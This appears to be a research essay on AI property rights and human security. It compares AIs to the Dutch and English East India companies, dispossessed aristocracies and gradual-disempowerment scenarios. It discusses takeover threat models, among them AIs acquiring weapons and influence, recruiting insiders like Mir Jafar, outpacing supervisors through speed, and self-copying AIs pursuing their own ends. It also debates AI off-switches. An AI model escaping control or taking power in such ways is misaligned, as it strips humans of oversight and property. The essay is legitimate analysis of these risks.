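An AI with property can buy chips, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that this matters only for moderately powerful AIs, because humans can control weak ones whether or not the AIs have rights, and very powerful ones can win regardless. In their model, war with moderately powerful AIs is practically certain if those AIs have no rights, so at worst rights delay it.

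But a delay can turn a war humans might have won into one they can't, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Whether AI rights make humans safer also depends on how likely war is without them. Suppose the chance of war is 50 per cent and humans would win 70 per cent of the time, which makes the risk of defeat 15 per cent. If rights delayed any war until humans were sure to lose, rights would make humans safer only by cutting the chance of war below 15 per cent.

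Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to invest in weapons and political influence or to improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use their computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation might not have hurt anyone yet. Rights make such punishments possible because they give AIs money and a future to lose. Humans could also prepare to cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than people. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement.

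These duties would work only while humans could detect violations and enforce the penalties. They would increasingly depend on AIs to read the reports, and a ban on buying influence would be hardest to enforce against the owners of most of the economy.

### What governments did to foreign mines

Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. That is mostly true today but was less true fifty years ago.

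In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants a copper mine needs a foreign company's money and skill, so it offers low taxes. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't take the mine away, the risk of finding no copper has passed, and local engineers have learned to run it. The government then has a strong incentive to renegotiate the deal.

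The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 seizures between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 foreign firms in 76 developing countries. Most governments picked particular foreign firms or industries and left the rest alone. Seizures peaked in the mid-1970s and were rare a decade later. Kobrin thought this was partly because governments had learned to get what they wanted from foreign firms through taxes and regulation.

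AIs would be in a weaker position than those firms because they would have no home government to complain on their behalf, but in a stronger one because their knowledge would keep advancing. Vernon's bargain tends to last longer where the technology keeps changing, because the host country still needs the next version. People might never learn to run an AI economy, whereas a government could learn to run a copper mine in a few years. But they might not have to learn, because an obedient AI could do the job of the local engineer and take over a seized data centre the same day.

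### When a tax becomes a seizure

A tax also takes property without the owner's consent, so lack of consent does not distinguish expropriation from taxation. International lawyers generally accept that a state owes no compensation for a genuine tax that applies to everyone and does not single out a group.

Governments have sometimes used taxes to disguise a seizure. In 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the country's largest copper mines, and President Salvador Allende then deducted "excess profits" going back to 1955 from the compensation. For the biggest mines, this left nothing to pay. In 2014 an international tribunal found that Russia had used tax demands to bankrupt the oil company Yukos and take its assets. The tribunal awarded the main shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

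The rate of a tax on AI wealth matters as much as its wording. If AIs owned 95 per cent of capital, they would pay nearly all of any general tax on it, even if the law never mentioned them. If an AI fund earns 20 per cent a year and the government takes 5 per cent of the fund at the end of each year, it still grows by 14 per cent annually. If the government takes more than about 17 per cent, the fund shrinks every year, which amounts to gradual confiscation. A levy can reasonably be called a tax if the law sets it in advance, treats human and AI owners alike and lets a normally successful investor keep growing. A levy that fails these tests looks more like expropriation.

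A steady annual tax on AI wealth can keep humans' share from dwindling away, so humans can stay rich without confiscating it. But the 5 per cent tax on the AI fund brings in only about 30 over four years and does not pass 100 until the tenth, so a government facing an election in four years might prefer to take the whole 100 now. If the property would be worth only a quarter as much without the AIs that run it, however, seizing it brings in 25, which is less than the tax raises before the election, and even a short-sighted government should choose the tax. Seizure would become more attractive again if the government had obedient replacements for those AIs.

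### What could make a human promise credible

The most direct safeguard is to give voters a financial stake in AI businesses. If pension funds held shares in most of them, a party that proposed to seize them would be proposing to cut pensions. AIs could also spread their property across many countries, so that no single government could take it all. The global capital tax that Trammell and Patel recommend would partly undo this protection, because governments that can agree on a tax rate can also agree to confiscate property.

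Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to dominate. Humans would be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which is better evidence of good faith than words. But to answer the worry that people could never take the rights back, they predict that humans would unite against AIs after a serious attack and that the rights probably wouldn't stop them. This makes early rights safer for humans but less convincing to AIs, especially well-behaved ones that might suffer for what another AI did.

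The kind of legal personhood AIs receive matters for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the private-law rights that corporations have. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) point out that a state's power to dissolve a corporation amounts to a kill switch. They suggest that in life-or-death conflicts, only the firmer rights of natural persons may reliably lead both sides to cooperate. They don't advocate building systems that would deserve such rights.

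Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have warned that AI rights could make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that American law already lets the government restrict people's liberty to protect the public, as in quarantine and pretrial detention. Courts could similarly allow a mandatory off-switch that suspends an AI and saves its weights and current state, subject to regular safety reviews, though permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

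A suspended AI could lose most of its share of the world's wealth even if nobody took its assets. If those assets were frozen for five years while the rest of the economy doubled every year, its share would fall by about 97 per cent. To make suspension fully reversible, a court would have to keep the AI's money invested.

Salib told Filan that each side might also have to restrain itself. The first AI to receive rights could agree not to improve itself explosively, and humans could agree not to keep building more capable rivals. He also suggested that AIs might owe their makers a share of their revenue, perhaps 15 or 20 per cent, until they had paid a fixed total. With such a cap, an AI would know in advance how much humans meant to take. The promise not to build rivals would be harder to keep, since no government could make it on behalf of developers in other countries.

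## Chartered companies that turned from trade to conquest

England chartered its East India Company in 1600, and the Dutch Republic chartered a rival in 1602. Both went to Asia to buy spices and cloth, and came to rule people who had once sold to them. They are the best-known examples of traders who became conquerors, and AIs that own property might do the same.

### Nutmeg from the Banda Islands

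In the early seventeenth century, all the world's nutmeg and mace came from the Banda Islands, east of Java, where about 15,000 people lived. *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (van Ittersum, 2016) reports that the islanders had largely stopped growing their own food and relied on Javanese merchants, who traded rice and cloth for spices.

The Dutch company had powers that normally belong to governments, including waging war and making treaties. In 1609 its commander, Pieter Verhoef, landed on one of the islands and began to build a fort. Islanders invited him to negotiate, then ambushed and killed him. His successor went to war and obtained a treaty that obliged the Bandanese to sell all their nutmeg and mace to the company. They also needed the Dutch governor's permission to buy rice from the Javanese. The leaders of two islands never agreed to the treaty. A contract of 1616, translated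 in *Treaties, Trade and Violence*, banned sales to all other buyers, including the English, French, Javanese and Malays. If outsiders got hold of any spices, the islanders had to help the Dutch recover them, by force if necessary.

The company often failed to bring enough rice and cloth, and the islanders often sold to others. They also looked for a protector, and in 1616 the people of one small island, Pulo Run, declared themselves subjects of the English king. But in 1619 the Dutch and English companies made an alliance that promised the English a third of the spices. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the Dutch governor-general, arrived in February 1621 with 16 warships and nearly 1,000 soldiers, and the few Englishmen still there did not resist the invasion. He executed 48 leading men and shipped almost 800 of their relatives to Java as slaves. Only about 1,000 of the original inhabitants remained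 on the islands. The company divided the land among European tenants and brought in slaves from across Asia to pick the nutmeg.

In 1641 the company shipped 386,048 pounds of nutmeg home and sold it for about 53 times what it had paid, according to Berends's *Slavery and the perkeniersstelsel on the Banda Islands in the 1690's* (2020). Pepper sold for less than three times its purchase price. These margins reflect the monopoly's value, but they don't measure how much the conquest added, because the contracts would also have created a monopoly if the islanders had kept to them. Armed trade was also expensive. The company's military spending was more than 400,000 guilders a year by 1609, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Dutch East India Company*.

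### Taxes from Bengal

The English company kept small trading settlements on the Indian coast, with fortified warehouses and a few guards. As early as 1686, it sent 19 ships and six companies of soldiers against the Mughal Empire, partly because its officers resented Mughal taxes. Jon Wilson's *India versus the East India Company*, in History Today, reports that the company lost badly and that the Mughals let it stay only because they thought its ships might be useful.

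For the next half-century the company mostly traded. Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, reports that the company's exports had levelled off by the 1720s and that it kept only a few hundred soldiers at each of its main ports. After Britain and France went to war in 1744, the British government sent troops, and the company recruited many more, including Indian soldiers known as sepoys. The French and the British lent their armies to rival claimants to Indian thrones in return for money or a share of the taxes.

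Meanwhile, Indian merchants and artisans were moving to Calcutta, where the Nawab, the ruler of Bengal, could not easily reach their wealth. In 1756 the company rejected an ultimatum from a new Nawab, Siraj-ud-daula, and he captured the town. Robert Clive retook it, then hired out the company's troops to conspirators who wanted to replace the Nawab with one of his generals, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive's 2,900 men defeated an army of perhaps 50,000, much of which stayed out of the fighting.

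Mir Jafar became Nawab, but the company removed him three years later and went to war with his successor in 1763. The successor allied with the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh, but the company defeated all three at Buxar in 1764 with about 6,150 men. The next year the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, worth about £3 million a year from some 20 million people. The company had previously brought silver to India to pay for its cargoes, but now it used the taxes it collected from Bengalis to buy their cloth.

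Famine struck Bengal in 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor two years later, estimated that it killed at least a third of the people, although some historians now think the toll was much lower. He told the directors in London that the company had still collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, because its officials had used force to keep collections up.

Bengal's taxes helped to pay for further conquests. Roy's *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010) puts the company's army at 153,000 in 1808, though Hodder Education Magazines' *Clive and Hastings in India* gives 260,000 for 1803. By Roy's estimates, revenue from British territory rose from £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in 1853. The British share of all government revenue in India rose from about a third in 1800 to more than 60 per cent in 1853. In 1857 many of the company's sepoys rebelled, and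 the Crown took over its territories the following year.

### Why the companies used force

The companies recruited soldiers to guard trade, but these soldiers could also fight wars of conquest. The English company had too few of them to threaten a large Indian state until the war with France brought reinforcements. Historians disagree about how much the soldiers' skill mattered. Marshall thinks well-drilled infantry and field guns were devastating at first, while Roy points out that Indian rulers were hiring European officers and adopting the same methods.

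Local divisions gave the companies allies and customers. Roy describes eighteenth-century India as a market for protection, in which weaker states paid stronger ones to defend them. Awadh became one of the English company's customers after the Battle of Buxar. By around 1790, Awadh's payments for defence came to about 74 per cent of its revenue, which left it little money to build an army that could resist the company.

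No court had authority over both the companies and the rulers they dealt with, so the stronger side decided what a contract meant. The Bandanese signed some of their contracts under threat, and the Dutch then treated every breach as grounds for war.

Taxing people paid the East India Company's officers better than trading with them. After Plassey, the British army and navy each received about £275,000 to share out, and commanders such as Clive received huge payments as well. The company itself did less well. In 1796–97 it spent 81 per cent of the revenue from its main Indian territories on the military, and its debts rose from 1.2 times its annual revenue in 1793 to more than three times in 1809. Conquest can therefore enrich the people who carry it out even when it is a poor investment for their employer.

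The English directors had expected this. They repeatedly told their employees to stay out of Indian politics and take no territory, because they doubted that trade could repay the expense. Their orders took months to arrive, and employees who had made fortunes from war had little reason to obey. The government in London didn't plan the conquests either, but it was reluctant to let the company fail. In 1756 the directors reminded a minister that the state received four times as much from duties on Asian goods as shareholders received in dividends.

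In the Dutch case, the pressure came from the directors in Amsterdam, who wanted a monopoly. In 1617 they wrote that they hoped to hear soon of the conquest of Pulo Run. Three of their most senior officials in Asia protested against keeping Asian merchants out of the islands. So although better control from Europe might have prevented the conquest of Bengal, it probably would not have saved the Bandanese.

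Historians also disagree about who started the conquest of Bengal. One group, which Marshall partly supports, sees the British as one more contender in Indian politics, who took over working systems of tax and credit with help from Indian bankers. Its critics, including Sushil Chaudhury, argue that the British engineered the crisis of 1756–57 and seized power in an armed coup. *Forging the Conqueror's Sword* (Welsch 2010) argues that rivalry with France can't explain why the first conquests happened in Bengal or began in 1756. Wilson thinks the company was violent from the start, and that strong Indian states kept it in check until the 1740s.

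### Companies that never conquered

Some East India companies are famous because they conquered, so they are a biased sample of chartered companies. The Levant Company traded in the Ottoman Empire from 1592 to 1825 without ruling any of it. Its members each traded for themselves, whereas the English East India Company traded in its own name and, as Wilson emphasises, used force to protect its interests. But not every company that traded in its own name became a conqueror. The Swedish East India Company, which operated from 1731 to 1813, traded this way and never governed a province. It made more than 130 voyages to Asia, mainly to the Chinese port of Canton.

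The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, relied on Indigenous trappers for furs and fought no war of conquest against them. Yet it claimed a vast area of what is now Canada under its charter, and in 1870 it transferred that claim to the Canadian government for £300,000 without the consent of the people who lived there.

The most informative comparison may be Japan, where the Dutch company that destroyed Bandanese society behaved meekly. In 1632 it handed one of its own officials to the Japanese authorities to settle a dispute. From 1641 it accepted confinement to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, where it traded for more than 150 years. Japan had a united government and a large army, while the Bandanese lived in quarrelling villages. The English company likewise submitted to the Mughals in 1690 and took Bengal later, when the empire was weak. The strength of the local state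 seems to have mattered more than how greedy or violent the company was.

### Kokotajlo on the conquistadors

AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses even more lopsided conquests by Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo disputes the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. These men started with a tiny fraction of the world's soldiers and wealth, and their technology was better than their opponents' but not enormously so. They relied on cunning and local allies to win. Kokotajlo estimates that 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native.

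Critics replied that European diseases contributed greatly to the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque, who usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. But Albuquerque's success was less complete than Kokotajlo suggests. He failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Asian merchants could keep sending spices to Egypt through the Red Sea.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had read more history and had not changed his mind. His cases are good evidence that a small force can sometimes conquer a large society, but they can't show how often such attempts succeed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived.

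### What could happen again with AI

AI firms might acquire force for defensive reasons, as the chartered companies did. A system that protects a bank's computers has to know how to break into them, and rival governments might pay AI firms for protection, as Awadh paid the English company. An AI might also need far less force of its own if it found someone inside a government who wanted its help to take power, as the English company found Mir Jafar.

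An AI's speed could isolate it from its supervisor much as distance isolated the companies' agents from their directors. An exchange of letters between London and Calcutta could take a year. For an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, waiting nine hours for a supervisor's reply would be like waiting a year. The supervisor still has better options than the directors had, including using other AIs to monitor the AI at the same speed and cutting its power. Those options would do little to prevent a conquest if the supervisor wanted it, as the Dutch directors did.

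Rivalry between European states gave the companies troops and made their governments afraid to restrain them. Rivalry between countries that develop AI could have the same effects. The lack of a common court is easier to avoid, because an AI firm inside a working state can be sued and made to pay, but this protection lasts only while the state is stronger than the firm. The Mughal Empire declined mostly for reasons other than the English company, whereas AIs that outcompeted humans might themselves weaken human governments, just by coming to own most of what those governments tax.

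Neither company was on course to own most of Asia by trading, so each could gain a great deal from force. AIs that were on course to own nearly everything would have much less reason to use force. The companies are therefore a better guide to a period when AIs have some military power but little property.

Another, less reassuring difference is that the English company needed millions of Bengali farmers alive and working to pay taxes, whereas the Dutch company wanted the Bandanese people's trees and could import other workers to tend them. Like the Dutch company, AIs that supplied their own labour would not need the people they conquered.

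### Keeping property without keeping power

Assadi uses British India to argue that the strong rarely take everything. The British did not confiscate all Indian property, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He thinks AIs are most likely to expropriate humans if a separate and very powerful AI society meets human society suddenly, and less likely to do so if AIs join human society gradually.

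The Banda Islands are a difficult case for this view. The Dutch took all the land there after trading for more than twenty years and signing treaties with local leaders. Their monopoly lasted until the early nineteenth century, so Banda seems a stronger example of profitable expropriation than Tasmania, which Assadi considers the most plausible one. He could reply that twenty years of contact did not bring the integration he has in mind, because the Dutch and the Bandanese never lived under the same law.

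Bengal supports him better, but property there came with strict conditions. In 1793 the company recognised landlords as owners, with firmer legal titles than before, and permanently fixed their taxes at about ten-elevenths of the rent they were then collecting. It auctioned the land of those who fell behind. Roy explains that officials saw the threat of sale as the best way to make landlords pay.

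Awadh's ruling family kept its throne and palaces for ninety years after Buxar. It paid for the company's troops, gave up about half its territory in 1801 and had less and less to govern. Its rulers turned to poetry and music, which British officials took as evidence that they were unfit to rule. The company annexed Awadh in 1856.

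## What became of wealthy classes that lost their function

Unlike Awadh's rulers, who lost their throne to a foreign company, other wealthy classes lost their function to new industries and stronger governments in their own countries. They are a closer comparison for humans who would live on capital while AIs did the work. Such humans would resemble an aristocracy whose farmers, factory workers and soldiers were all AIs.

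The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital will not keep humans in charge, and compares them to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before industrialisation. Factories, canals and railways needed large investments, which aristocrats were in the best position to make. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats had become a minor force, in some countries without any violence.

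Millidge thinks landowners declined partly because the new wealth took forms they did not understand. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy a share. Landowners who did invest had little control over managers who knew the business better. Countries where aristocrats kept control mostly failed to industrialise, and other countries outcompeted them.

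If newcomers capture even part of the growth on the original owners' capital, the owners' share of wealth shrinks each time the economy doubles. Suppose newcomers capture half of that growth and keep all the growth on their own capital. After ten doublings, the original owners hold about 6 per cent of the wealth but are 58 times as rich as when they started. If newcomers capture only 1 per cent of that growth, the original owners still hold half the wealth after about 138 doublings. Ten doublings take more than two centuries if the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, but less than a year in Hanson's em economy.

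Barnett accepts that aristocrats lost influence but points out that many stayed rich or grew richer. Most industrial wealth did not come at their expense, and some of them invested in industry. He also thinks they had no common interest in holding everyone else back, because each could gain personally from reform. Millidge largely agrees about living standards, and writes that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did centuries ago. They disagree mainly about how much losing control matters.

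One reader of Millidge's essay observed that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still rich on average. Another replied that people notice the royal families that survived and forget the rest. Britain, where the decline was gentle, is also the example most familiar to English-speaking readers, so it helps to compare it with countries where the old owners fared worse.

| Group | What they lost | Compensation | What followed |
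|---|---|---|---|
| French nobles | Feudal dues, 1789–93, and émigrés' land from 1792 | Almost none for the dues, bonds for the land in 1825 | Many kept or recovered estates |
| Japanese samurai | Hereditary stipends, 1876 | Bonds paying 25 to 98 per cent of the old income | Most had to find work, and some invested in banks |
| British landowners | Political control, mostly 1832–1911, and much land after 1918 | Market prices for land they sold | Slow decline, though some families are still very rich |
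| Russian nobles | All their land, 1917 | None | Exile, poverty or persecution |
| Japanese landlords | Most of the farmland they rented out, from 1946 | Payments that inflation made almost worthless | Many kept a small farm or took jobs |
| Indian princes | Guaranteed payments, 1971 | None | Some prospered in politics or hotels, others sold their palaces |

### Samurai who became bondholders

The samurai were hereditary warriors who made up about 5 per cent of Japan's population. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868 put a new central government in power, they lost their monopoly on military and political office. The government created a conscript army in 1873, but it was still spending between a quarter and a third of its budget on samurai stipends. *The Samurai Bond*, by Basco and Tang, describes how the government replaced the stipends in 1876 with bonds worth about 174 million yen.

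The terms were much harsher for the rich. These examples follow from the government's conversion scale for hereditary stipends:

| Old yearly income (yen) | Value of bonds (yen) | Interest rate | New yearly income (yen) | Share of old income kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 280 | 7% | 19.6 | 98% |
| 120 | 1,320 | 6% | 79.2 | 66% |
| 6,000 | 42,000 | 5% | 2,100 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 5% | 25,000 | 25% |

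A family that kept 98 per cent of a tiny stipend was still poor, and high inflation soon reduced what the interest on its bonds could buy. Samurai rioted in several regions, and the new army put down their largest rebellion in 1877. Other samurai put their bonds into banks, which an 1876 law allowed to count the bonds as capital. By 1879, samurai and nobles had supplied 76 per cent of the capital of Japan's national banks. But Basco and Tang also report that only 27 per cent of the bonds, by value, went into these banks, and some historians doubt that samurai were good investors.

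### Slow decline in Britain, sudden ruin in Russia

In the mid-nineteenth century, a few thousand families owned more than half of Britain's farmland. Grain from North America helped halve the price of wheat between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell too. Voting reforms weakened landowners' hold on the House of Commons, and in 1911 Parliament ended the House of Lords' veto over most laws.

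Britain also taxed fortunes at death through estate duty, whose top rate rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. If a fortune passes to an heir every 30 years, a 40 per cent duty is equivalent to an annual tax of about 1.7 per cent, and an 80 per cent duty to about 5.2 per cent. A family whose wealth grew by 3 per cent a year after its spending would therefore get richer at the 1919 rate and poorer at the 1949 rate. But many families avoided much of the duty by giving property to their heirs early.

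Landowners whose estates included coal or city property did much better than those who had only farms. The Grosvenors, dukes of Westminster, owned Mayfair and Belgravia in London and are still one of Britain's richest families. Other landowners married into new money. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American heiress whose family gave him about $2.5 million in railway shares.

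Russian nobles had also been declining for decades before the 1917 revolution. When the tsar freed the serfs in 1861, the state gave nobles bonds for the land that went to peasants, but much of the money paid off their mortgages. By the First World War they had sold about half of the land they had kept. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished private landownership without compensation. A few months later they repudiated the state's debts, so nobles who had moved their money from land into government bonds lost it too. The Soviet constitution of 1918 also denied the vote to people who lived on interest or rent.

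### Guaranteed payments that were easy to afford

Several hundred princes handed over their states to India in the late 1940s in return for tax-free annual payments, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. By 1970 these payments came to roughly a thousandth of the central government's spending. A bill to abolish them failed in the upper house that September, when the vote of 149 to 75 fell a fraction of a vote short of the required two-thirds. India's president then withdrew recognition from the princes, but the Supreme Court overruled him. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a large majority in the March 1971 election, and her government amended the constitution that December to end the payments.

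The princes' case counts against the hope that humans will be safe because supporting them would take so little. The princes had a written guarantee and a court willing to enforce it, and paying them was a trivial expense. The guarantee ended after 21 years because the people who could change the constitution already had the territory they had wanted from the princes and had no further use for the bargain.

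### Privileges without duties

The politician and historian Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, asked why feudal rights had provoked the most hatred where they were lightest. In parts of Germany, peasants still owed their lords three days' work a week and could not marry or move away without permission. French peasants had been free for centuries, and many owned land. But they paid local nobles when they bought a field or used the nobles' mill, and the nobles' game ate their crops.

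Tocqueville thought French peasants found feudal and Church dues harder to bear because they were free and owned land. A tenant could deduct the tithe, a tax for the Church, from his rent, but an owner had to pay it himself. French nobles had also stopped governing the countryside. People had once put up with the nobles' privileges in return for order, justice and help for the weak, but royal officials and elected villagers had taken over nearly all of this work. English landowners still ran their counties, and English people hardly noticed similar dues.

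In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued as a general rule that "wealth without visible function is much more intolerable" than exploitation or oppression. She thought this helped to explain the timing of modern antisemitism, though not the catastrophe that followed.

Evidence from France is mixed. Degrave, in *When does local representation matter?*, compared provinces that the Crown taxed directly with provinces where assemblies dominated by nobles, clergy and city mayors negotiated and collected the taxes. Between 1661 and 1789, people in provinces with assemblies rebelled less over taxes but more often against local elites. If governing made elites more acceptable, one would expect fewer rebellions against them. Degrave suggests that these elites used their freedom from royal supervision to take more from peasants. The comparison does not fully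 refute Tocqueville, because a province could have a powerful assembly while individual lords did nothing for their villages. The provinces may also have differed in ways that Degrave could not measure.

Russia partly supports Tocqueville's argument that people resent nobles who keep their privileges after they stop governing. In 1762 Peter III freed nobles from compulsory state service but left their serfs in bondage, and many peasants came to feel that their own obligation should have ended too. The serfs were not freed until 1861. But Russian nobles continued to govern. From 1889, officials called land captains, whom the government drew mainly from the local nobility, had wide powers over peasants. Peasants resented the land captains, and these powers did not save the nobles in 1917.

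British landowners gave up most of their political role between 1880 and 1914 without provoking a revolution. They may have been safer because they had few special rights left and mostly collected ordinary rents, which any owner could charge. The Indian princes' loss of function did not make voters hate them. In 1962 Gayatri Devi, the wife of the former ruler of Jaipur, won more than three-quarters of the vote in her constituency, but India still ended its payments to the princes in 1971.

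These cases suggest that when a class loses its function, others have one less reason to keep paying it, though they do not reliably come to hate it. The distinction between ordinary property and special rights could matter to humans in an AI economy. Dividends from shares that anyone can buy would resemble British rents, while a tax that AIs paid only to humans would be more like a feudal due, even if humans needed it to preserve their share of the wealth.

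### What separated decline from ruin

War accompanied most of the worst outcomes. France began to sell émigrés' land after it went to war in 1792, and the next year it cancelled the dues that peasants were supposed to buy out, without compensating the owners. Russia's nobles lost everything during the First World War. Japan's landlords lost most of their farmland after the country's defeat in the Second World War, under pressure from American occupiers, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 per cent to 10 per cent.

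The essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* predicts that war would also ruin people who owned AI companies. A government fighting for survival would want their factories and aircraft, the owners could offer nothing in return, and obedient AIs would keep working under the new owner. Aristocrats at least supplied officers. According to David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), one in five of the British and Irish peers and peers' sons who served in the First World War died, compared with one in eight of all servicemen. The essay also predicts that governments at war would hand their own decisions to AIs and eventually have no humans in charge.

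The essay's argument relies on owners having little political power, which was not true of every declining class. British peers sat in Parliament and delayed reforms for decades. Japan's samurai were unusual because many of the officials who abolished their stipends came from lower-ranking samurai families, and those officials gave the poorest samurai the best terms. Members of a dispossessed class seem to do better when their relatives and former colleagues write the rules.

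Shared law also helped Britain's aristocrats, because estate duty fell on factory owners and bankers too, who had the same reasons as dukes to resist higher rates. By contrast, only the princes received the payments that India abolished. Diversification protected families from falling wheat prices, but it did little against a government that rejected private fortunes. Russian nobles needed property abroad, and humans may have nowhere comparable to hold property if AIs dominate everywhere.

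### Families that recovered

Wealthy families often recover from losses that look permanent. *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change* (2017) traced the fathers of 2,980 members of Japan's government elite after the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Few sons of the old elite held these positions during the transition, but their share rose again once the new regime was secure. The share of commoners' sons rose throughout. In surveys taken about a century after the Restoration, samurai descendants still had better jobs on average than other people, although the gap had narrowed with each generation.

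Similar patterns appear after much larger shocks. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Ager, Boustan and Eriksson studied white families in the American South whose wealth fell when slavery ended. By 1900, slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with the sons of families that had been equally rich but owned fewer slaves, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely. Marriage and connections to other elite families seem to have helped more than business skills. Alesina and colleagues (2020) found that Chinese people whose grandparents belonged to the elite before the Communist revolution earned about 16 per cent more than others, even though the Communists had confiscated their families' land and other wealth.

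This persistence is less reassuring for humans than it seems. The families lost property but could still pass on education, habits and contacts, which were valuable because other people wanted to hire or marry their children. If AIs did all the work better than people, a good education would no longer help those children earn back the lost wealth.

### Where the comparison fails

Displaced aristocrats could live on ordinary wages. Former samurai became teachers, policemen and clerks, and some Russian exiles drove taxis in Paris. Industrialisation eventually raised wages, so a nobleman's grandson with no inheritance could still live comfortably. If full automation left no jobs that paid a living wage, humans who lost their capital would depend on charity or the state, so even a small risk of expropriation would be much more serious for them than it was for aristocrats.

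Aristocrats could also join the class that displaced them. British industrialists wanted titles, country houses and aristocratic sons-in-law, and landowners wanted the industrialists' money. AIs might not want anything comparable from humans, and humans cannot join them through marriage. If it ever becomes possible, some people might join them by becoming software, as Millidge and Barnett both suggest.

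Other differences favour humans. Aristocrats were a small minority who had to persuade or control everyone else, whereas humans would begin with all the votes and nearly all the property. Loyal AIs would give humans an even greater advantage, one that no real aristocracy had. One of Millidge's critics argued that if developers could make AIs reliably loyal without making them less competitive, humans would resemble aristocrats whose workers and factory managers were all devoted to enriching them. Millidge doubts that humans could keep this advantage forever, because in a large and varied population of AIs, those that began to copy themselves and act for their own ends would tend to spread.

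## Whether humans stay secure in an economy AIs own

Humans in a peacefully outcompeted world might own shares, houses and pensions but do none of the work that pays for them. They would depend on others to respect what they own. According to the postponement argument, that dependence would eventually cost them their security, so dominance won without coercion only delays disempowerment. The argument has four steps:

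1. A claim to wealth is worth something only if someone enforces it.
2. States have enforced ordinary people's claims largely because they needed those people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and voters.
3. AIs will do the work and the fighting, and will produce most of the income that governments tax.
4. Human claims will therefore last only as long as those who can revoke them choose to leave them alone.

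### Testing the premises

Most people respect property even when no police officer is watching. In an economy run by AIs, the security of human property would depend mostly on whether AIs did the same. If fear for their own property stopped AIs from robbing humans, as Assadi argued on AXRP, human property claims could survive without human enforcers.

States have often treated their people better because they needed them. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education to develop their economies and became democracies about two generations later. But being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment, since slave owners needed their slaves. It isn't always necessary either, because many states support severely disabled people who will never work. Sympathy and family ties also protect people, though AIs might not feel either.

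It is also uncertain whether AIs will replace all human work. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces a much-discussed chart of collapsing wages to one of several scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh. In that scenario, useful tasks have a maximum complexity, so machines eventually do them all. In another, tasks can become ever more complex, and workers keep their share of income, at least at first. Growing complexity protects people only while some work remains too complex for AIs.

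Humans could lose political power even if they kept the vote. A vote matters only if officials carry out the result, and more and more officials would be AIs.

Even if every premise is true, humans would be vulnerable but would keep their claims until someone revoked them. If the chance of that is a constant 1 per cent a year, humans have about a 50 per cent chance of losing their claims within 69 years, and are almost certain to lose them eventually. If it starts at 1 per cent but halves every ten years, the total risk never exceeds about 13 per cent. Lasting security therefore requires the yearly risk to keep falling.

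### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues explain how human participation could become unnecessary even if no AI seeks power. In their account, people influence society explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies, cultures and states need human work and thought to function. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

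In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. Firms supply coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. As AIs replace workers, less money reaches households through wages. Companies that keep humans in charge also lose business to companies that don't. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the hypothetical example of a board that overrules its AIs, after which the share price plummets because the AIs had a much better strategy. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

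Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. If AIs produced and consumed most published material, they could keep such an ideology alive. Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, as an early and fairly harmless example of an idea suited to spreading through machines. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

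Governments need citizens to pay taxes, and soldiers and officials to follow orders. If soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, the crowd can overthrow the government. AI soldiers and police could remove this check, and taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AIs to draft, interpret and carry out the laws.

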